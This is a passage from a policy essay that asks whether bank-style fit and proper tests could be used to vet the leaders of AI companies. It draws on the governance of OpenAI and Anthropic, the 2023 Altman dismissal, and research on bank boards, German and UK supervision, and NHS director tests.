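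The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the company. Microsoft owned roughly 27% but had no say over the board. Nearly all the company's directors, including Altman, also sit on the Foundation's board, so the company board that would dismiss him is overseen largely by its own members. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Campaigners want OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after the listing.

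Anthropic divides control between two single shares, neither of which carries a right to profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust uses one to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In 2023 the trust could choose only one of five directors, with a plan to reach three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

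On paper, then, the trustees can have Amodei dismissed by replacing directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust in practice. He also thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

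A 10% ownership test would fit Anthropic badly if it were applied to each person separately. The figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, imply that each of the seven founders owns only about 1.4% of the company, although together they hold just over half of the general votes with about a tenth of the stock. A drafter would have to copy the parts of bank law that count votes and appointment rights and combine the holdings of people acting together.

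Meta and SpaceX are simpler, because the chief executive of each also controls it. Zuckerberg owns well under a fifth of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he has about 60% of the votes. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, and filings from before SpaceX went public in June show that he had almost 80% of its votes. Each man therefore elects the board that would have to dismiss him.

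### November 2023

Formal control can also give its holder little real power. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear legal authority to do so, and Altman had no controlling votes to stop it.

Within three days of Sam Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. Employees and an investor held the decisive power, though none of them had a vote on the board.

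A regulator's refusal might be harder to reverse than the OpenAI board's decision to remove Altman. The staff's threat to leave was credible because he could lead them elsewhere, and a law that barred him from running any frontier developer would have prevented that, including at Microsoft. An ECB approval covers only one post at one bank, so an AI law would need a wider ban for the most serious cases. Even then, the engineers could still leave rather than work for his successor.

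The episode would also come up in any later test of Altman. The ECB requires candidates to declare a dismissal from a position of trust, even without a court case. But a law firm's review in 2024 found that his conduct had not required his removal, so the examiner would be assessing a dismissal that his company had reversed and partly disowned.

### Refusing a founder who keeps his votes

If a regulator found Zuckerberg unfit to be chief executive, he could still elect the directors who chose his replacement. The finding would have some effect, because the new chief executive would have legal duties and could lose her own approval, but she would also know that Zuckerberg could have her dismissed.

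A forced sale would deal with this more thoroughly. Meta's ten-vote shares generally turn into ordinary ones when their holder sells them, so no buyer would gain his control. But forcing the sale of a stake worth well over $100 billion would push down the price for every other shareholder, and a court would want very strong grounds for it. At Anthropic a forced sale would make no sense, because the founders' share brings no income and a buyer would be paying only for control.

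Suspending votes is less drastic and can be reversed, but suspending the whole of Anthropic's founder share would penalise six founders for the failings of one. A drafter could adapt one of the company's own rules. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. A law could treat a rejected controller's votes the same way, so that he kept his shares but no longer decided how they voted. This seems the best available remedy, though it would do nothing about the kind of loyalty that brought Altman back.

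Bank supervisors usually assess a buyer before the purchase. AI founders already hold their voting rights, so a new law would have to take those rights away, which is much harder to defend in court than refusing a new buyer.

### Loyalty to whom?

OpenAI and Anthropic are also nonprofit hybrids, companies whose pursuit of profit is constrained by a nonprofit, a trust or a stated public purpose. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not investors' interests. Anthropic's directors must balance investors' interests against those of the people affected and the company's public purpose. Voting to delay a model that testers consider dangerous, at a cost of billions in lost sales, could therefore be a strict duty for a director at OpenAI but a matter of judgement at Anthropic.

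A leader can be loyal to a company's mission without being cautious. Someone who sincerely believes that humanity will benefit most if OpenAI develops AGI first might release a model early in good faith.

Bank directors, like the leaders of AI companies, owe duties to their companies, but the ECB's main concern is whether a candidate will manage the bank soundly and prudently. An AI test could likewise use public safety as its standard for every developer, whatever its charter. Some leaders would then pass despite neglecting their company's mission, and someone else would have to enforce that mission.

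For OpenAI, that falls to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions before they let it restructure in 2025. Besides the rule on safety decisions, the concessions give the Foundation's safety committee the power to halt a model's release. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. The attorneys general also get regular meetings, 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, and experts at the Foundation's expense. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments or its directors misuse charitable assets, but they have no power to approve a chief executive.

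Not For Private Gain reviewed the commitments in September and rated three as potentially breached, including the rule on safety decisions and the promise to give the nonprofit enough staff. The campaigners had no access to OpenAI's internal records, and they rated many other commitments "presumed compliant" for lack of evidence. Their complaint that OpenAI had not named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board appears out of date since Christiano's appointment. But they found that OpenAI has never published its definition of "safety and security", and without a published definition outsiders can't tell how much the attorneys general could enforce.

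Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general negotiated similar terms with it. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balancing duty, but not members of the public harmed by a bad decision.

### Leaders in another country

Banking supervisors divide the work when a bank operates abroad. The home supervisor oversees the whole group, including its top managers. The host supervisor vets the directors of a local subsidiary and can also assess the foreign parent as its owner. The host has less authority over branches, which aren't separate companies. Draft EU guidelines would require branches of non-EU banks to assess their heads of internal control and the people who direct the branch, according to Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA and the EBA consult on draft suitability Guidelines under CRD6*. The home authority remains responsible for overseeing the bank's chief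 executive.

Host countries accept this because they trust the home supervisor, and they have learned to check whether that trust is justified. After authorities in several countries shut down the bank BCCI in 1991, Congress told the Federal Reserve not to let a foreign bank open a branch unless its home authority supervised the entire group. If Europe applied that condition to AI, it would have to turn away every American developer, because the United States has no such supervisor for AI companies.

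A host country could try to assess foreign leaders itself, but it would have little leverage over them, because a developer can serve customers in Paris from computers in Texas without a local subsidiary. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but vetting that representative would reveal nothing about the person who decides when to release a model.

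That leaves the threat of closing the market. The EU is large enough for the threat to have some effect, although its own businesses would lose access to the model and the developer's home government might retaliate. If a smaller country made the same threat, the developer would probably just leave.

Closing the market has even less effect when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the company's chatbot later that month, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The weights could still be downloaded, and anyone with suitable computers could run or alter R1, so a finding that DeepSeek's founder was unfit would not have recalled any copies.

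A test could make a difference before the next release, but for DeepSeek the authority with power over releases is in Beijing. Italy could still regulate Italian companies that offer services built on DeepSeek's model, but this would not stop someone from running the model privately to help with an attack.

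## Whether vetting individuals prevents systemic harm

Even if a country could enforce a fit and proper test on AI leaders, the test might not prevent systemic harm, which spreads well beyond one firm and its customers, as in a banking crisis or a large-scale AI disaster. Vetting helps only if leaders differ in how much risk their companies take, the test identifies the dangerous ones, and rejecting them makes the public safer.

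Nobody has applied a fit and proper test to AI leaders, so the evidence comes from banks and from English hospitals, which borrowed the test in 2014. There is good evidence that bank leaders affect risk. The evidence on identifying risky leaders is discouraging, and there is very little evidence on whether vetting has reduced harm.

### What a CV leaves out

A bank that takes a lot of risk may have a reckless chief executive or may simply be in a risky business. Hagendorff, Saunders and colleagues (2017), in *The Wolves of Wall Street*, separated the two by studying managers who changed banks, such as Jamie Dimon, who ran Bank One before he moved to JPMorgan. These moves also linked banks, which let the researchers estimate the influence of colleagues who did not move. Their sample covered 776 managers at 74 US bank holding companies between 1992 and 2010.

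One study of bank managers looked at eight business policies, such as how heavily a bank relied on deposits and how many derivatives it held for trading. Lasting differences between individual managers, or "styles", accounted for an average of 28% of what the statistical models could explain, and 48% for derivatives. But age, education, career history and similar public facts explained only about 5% of the variation in style, so two managers with near-identical CVs could run the same bank quite differently.

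The published version, *The Wolves of Wall Street?* (Hagendorff, Saunders and colleagues, 2021), covers only chief executives, finance chiefs and bank risk. It found that a bank's risk changed by abnormally large amounts when one of these managers left, even when the departure plausibly had nothing to do with the state of the bank. By contrast, Fee and colleagues (2013) had found no significant change in companies' financing or investment after chief executives left for similarly unrelated reasons. In the 2021 study, personal attributes again explained only a small share of a manager's effect. *Manager characteristics and the informativeness of banks' loan loss provisioning* (Bischof and Rudolf, 2025) also finds that individuals matter, with managers explaining about 19% of banks' loan loss provisions, the money set aside for loans that may go bad.

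These results weaken the case for a test that relies on CVs. They are less damaging to the rest of a supervisor's work, because the biographical data covered things such as age, education and careers rather than lawsuits, references or interviews. A preference for derivatives is also not the same as dishonesty. An examiner with a full file might do much better than 5%.

These managers' pay partly reflected their effect on risk, which suggests that the boards that hired them knew something about them that their CVs didn't show. A regulator could try to learn this from the directors, but some of them wanted the risk. In the 2017 version, boards that were more closely aligned with shareholders were also more likely to hire aggressive risk-takers. If a regulator had rejected one such candidate, the same board might well have looked for another whose record raised fewer concerns.

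### Expert boards in the financial crisis

Bank supervisors also check what directors know. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum scored the supervisory boards of 29 large German banks using 14 yes-or-no questions about each member's education, financial experience and management experience. Banks with higher-scoring boards lost less in the crisis of 2007–2009. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) add that many directors of state-owned banks understood little about complex financial products. They think this helps explain the disastrous losses at banks such as Sachsen LB.

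Fernandes and Fich (2009), in *Does Financial Experience Help Banks during Credit Crises?*, measured how many years the outside directors of 398 US banks had worked in finance. Before the crisis, this experience made no difference to share returns. In 2007 and 2008, when the average bank lost 40% of its market value, an extra 3.8 years per director was associated with a return about 4 percentage points higher. Among banks with less experienced boards, 4.7% failed, compared with 1% of the others, or roughly nine failures against two.

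The version that Fernandes and Fich published in 2023 is less useful to someone drafting a fit and proper test. According to Hau and colleagues' summary, experience gained inside the bank had a clear benefit, but the benefit of experience gained elsewhere was uncertain. An examiner couldn't look for inside experience when vetting a newcomer, who would have none.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US bank holding companies whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the financial crisis and did markedly worse during it. They reject the explanation that powerful chief executives had picked experts who wouldn't challenge them. They believe the directors supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory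 Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009 and found that more expertise was also associated with more risk, but not with better performance.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Hau and Thum studied very large banks, some with boards that barely understood the business, and measured losses. Froneberg and colleagues studied regional lenders and inferred expertise from each director's profession. Entrepreneurs were the largest group of professionals on those boards, and the researchers suspect they were overconfident. Perhaps some knowledge keeps a board from taking risks by accident, and much more helps it take risks deliberately. That would fit several of these results, but none of the researchers tested it. It also doesn't explain why the two American studies disagree, although the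 weaker 2023 result narrows the gap between them.

Hau and colleagues report that the vast majority of later studies link competent boards to better results. Their table leaves out Minton's study and Froneberg's. They accept that correlation is not proof, but ask why successful banks would pay for competent directors who contributed nothing. One possible answer is that capable people prefer to join well-run banks.

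If Minton and colleagues are right, some of the directors who did the most damage would have passed a fit and proper test. They understood finance and served their shareholders, and the public paid when the risks went wrong. A board of AI experts could similarly approve a dangerous release because its members understand how much the release is worth.

### Germany after 2009

All these studies compare boards. Vetting decides who may join a board, and it might not produce expert boards even if such boards are useful. Germany provides a rough check, because in 2009 it gave its financial supervisor, BaFin, the power to vet supervisory board members and dismiss those who were unqualified, untrustworthy or negligent.

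Hau and colleagues scored the 2023 boards of the 17 banks that remained from the original 29, using the same 14 questions. Most had improved only slightly. State-owned banks still lagged, and the ranking of the banks had changed little in 15 years. Some of the improvement in education may only reflect that more people now go to university. BaFin had rejected very few candidates since 2010. Hau and colleagues blame the legal standard, which requires directors to understand the bank's business and be able to assess its risks. They call it a "very soft criterion" that gives BaFin no real power to turn people away.

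Swiss officials were no stricter, according to the journalist Dirk Schütz, whom Hau and colleagues quote. In 2015 they let Credit Suisse appoint the head of a drug company and Sebastian Thrun, an expert on self-driving cars, to its board. The bank ran into its final crisis in 2023, but it had many other problems, so this doesn't prove that better vetting would have saved it.

A low number of refusals would not matter if the test kept unsuitable people from being nominated, which is how the ECB explains its own low numbers. But if BaFin's powers had deterred many unqualified people, the scores of German boards should have risen by more than they did. The scores would not show whether fewer dishonest people had applied, because the 14 questions concern qualifications.

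The German follow-up tests vetting more directly than the other studies here, but still not very directly. It compares the same banks before and after the law changed, without a comparison group of similar banks that were not subject to the new rules. It also measures the directors' backgrounds rather than whether the banks became safer.

Researchers could do better by using existing differences in the rules, for example by comparing banks in euro-area countries with and without pre-approval. Britain's plan to drop pre-approval for some posts would allow another comparison. Because bank failures are rare, such a study would probably have to measure risk-taking rather than failures.

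### What British bankers say

Evidence on the UK's SM&CR comes mostly from people who work under it, and it concerns personal accountability more than vetting. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions about three years after the regime began. According to Mondaq, it concluded that banks had become more cautious and that there had been "a meaningful and tangible change in culture, behaviour and attitudes towards risk". The change was less evident among more junior staff. Senior managers and their trade association both have an interest in reporting that managers have become more careful.

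Hickman and Brener interviewed senior insiders for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* in the regime's eighth year and heard a more mixed account. Some thought managers now made decisions more conscientiously and documented them better. Others described a "cover your back" mentality, with managers calling in lawyers and avoiding risk. At an AI company, the same fear of blame could lead a manager to delay a dangerous release or to avoid putting her doubts in writing.

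The interviewees also said that some firms write vague references for former employees because they worry about being sued over negative ones. They generally thought the regime had made little difference to recruitment, but some firms told the government it was deterring candidates from abroad.

Regulators have punished few people under the regime. In the best-known early case, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Hickman and Brener found that insiders disagreed about whether the small number of cases meant the regime had failed. Some experts argue that its main purpose is to prevent misconduct, so a low number of punishments could be a good sign. As with refusals, counting cases can't show whether these experts are right.

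### The test in English hospitals

England's health service adopted a fit and proper person test after a public inquiry into terrible care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust. The government promised that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, would be able to bar unfit directors, but the law didn't include that power when the test came into force on 27 November 2014. Each NHS trust, the organisation that runs one or more hospitals, has to test its own directors. The commission checks whether the trust followed a proper process and doesn't judge whether the director is fit.

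The government later asked the barrister Tom Kark to examine whether the test was working. Kark and Russell (2019), in *A review of the Fit and Proper Person Test*, concluded that it neither ensured that directors were fit nor stopped unfit ones from moving around the system. Trusts checked fairly vigorously for bankruptcy and criminal convictions. They checked competence much less, partly because nobody had set criteria for it.

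Records were poor as well. Fewer than 3,000 people sat on the boards of England's 229 trusts, yet nobody kept a central list of even the chief executives. Some directors who had committed misconduct left with a pay-off, a confidentiality clause and a bland reference, so the next trust could hire them without knowing about the misconduct. A trust could also misuse the test by digging up old complaints against someone it wanted to remove.

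Kark and Russell recommended a list of core competencies, a national database, compulsory full references and a body that could bar directors for serious misconduct. They decided against an outside regulator to oversee appointments because trusts might then feel less responsible for their own choices. They were also wary of simply making the test harder because good candidates were already scarce. In one survey, 37% of trusts had a vacancy for at least one executive director.

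In July 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health bosses won't be rewarded for failure under new regulations* announced that the regulator for professions such as paramedics would get the power to bar board-level directors, and the managers who report to them, for serious misconduct. The PSA (2026), which oversees the health regulators, still called the scheme "proposed" in September, almost twelve years after the test began. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that a barring list usually names unsuitable people and does not certify anyone else as fit.

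Another inquiry reported that same month on failures at the Countess of Chester Hospital between 2015 and 2018, when the test was already in force. It found that earlier action would have saved some babies' lives, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026). The inquiry criticised the hospital's chief executive, who later took a leadership role elsewhere in the NHS (Ham, *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, 2026). The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* also cites a general who had reviewed NHS leadership and thought too many people reached the top without proven skills.

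Hospitals used a weak version of the test, so their experience does not show that a stronger one would fail. But a test for AI leaders would start with some of the same weaknesses, including limited records and no agreed standard of competence. A power to bar people would help less in AI than in hospitals, because it protects the next employer after someone has done harm at the last one, and the main fear about AI is a single disaster that nobody could undo. Barring people could still deal with lesser misconduct, such as hiding an incident from a regulator.

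### Five unfit leaders in a hundred

Any test will also make mistakes. If 5 of 100 leaders are unfit, a test that catches 40% of the unfit and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will catch 2 unfit leaders, miss 3 and flag 9 or 10 fit ones. Only about one in six of the leaders it flags will be unfit. Among those who pass, about 3.4% will be unfit, compared with 5% of the original group.

The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common unfitness is. Someone who believes the race to build powerful AI attracts reckless people might estimate that 20 in 100 leaders are unfit. The same test would then catch 8 of them, miss the other 12 and wrongly flag 8 sound leaders, so half of the people it flagged would be unfit.

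A regulator could reduce wrongful refusals by treating a flag as a reason to look more closely, as the ECB does when a candidate lacks ten years' experience. A closer look might clear most of the 9 or 10 sound people who were flagged, but it would not catch the 3 unfit leaders who had already passed.

The number of people leading frontier AI companies is closer to ten than a hundred. If each of ten leaders has a 5% chance of being unfit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unfit is about 40%. If all ten had to pass the test, and anyone who failed was replaced by someone who passed, that chance would fall to about 29%. This reduction is worthwhile when the possible harm is catastrophic, and it might justify turning away a sound candidate. But the remaining risk is still large, because one developer run by an unfit person could be enough to cause a disaster.

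This calculation assumes that a fit leader is a safe one, which the American banking data only partly support. Managers' styles accounted for 28% of the variation the models explained, and the bank itself, the period and other influences accounted for the rest. If an AI developer in a close race replaced an unfit leader, a fit successor might still release the same model, only a month later than the predecessor would have.
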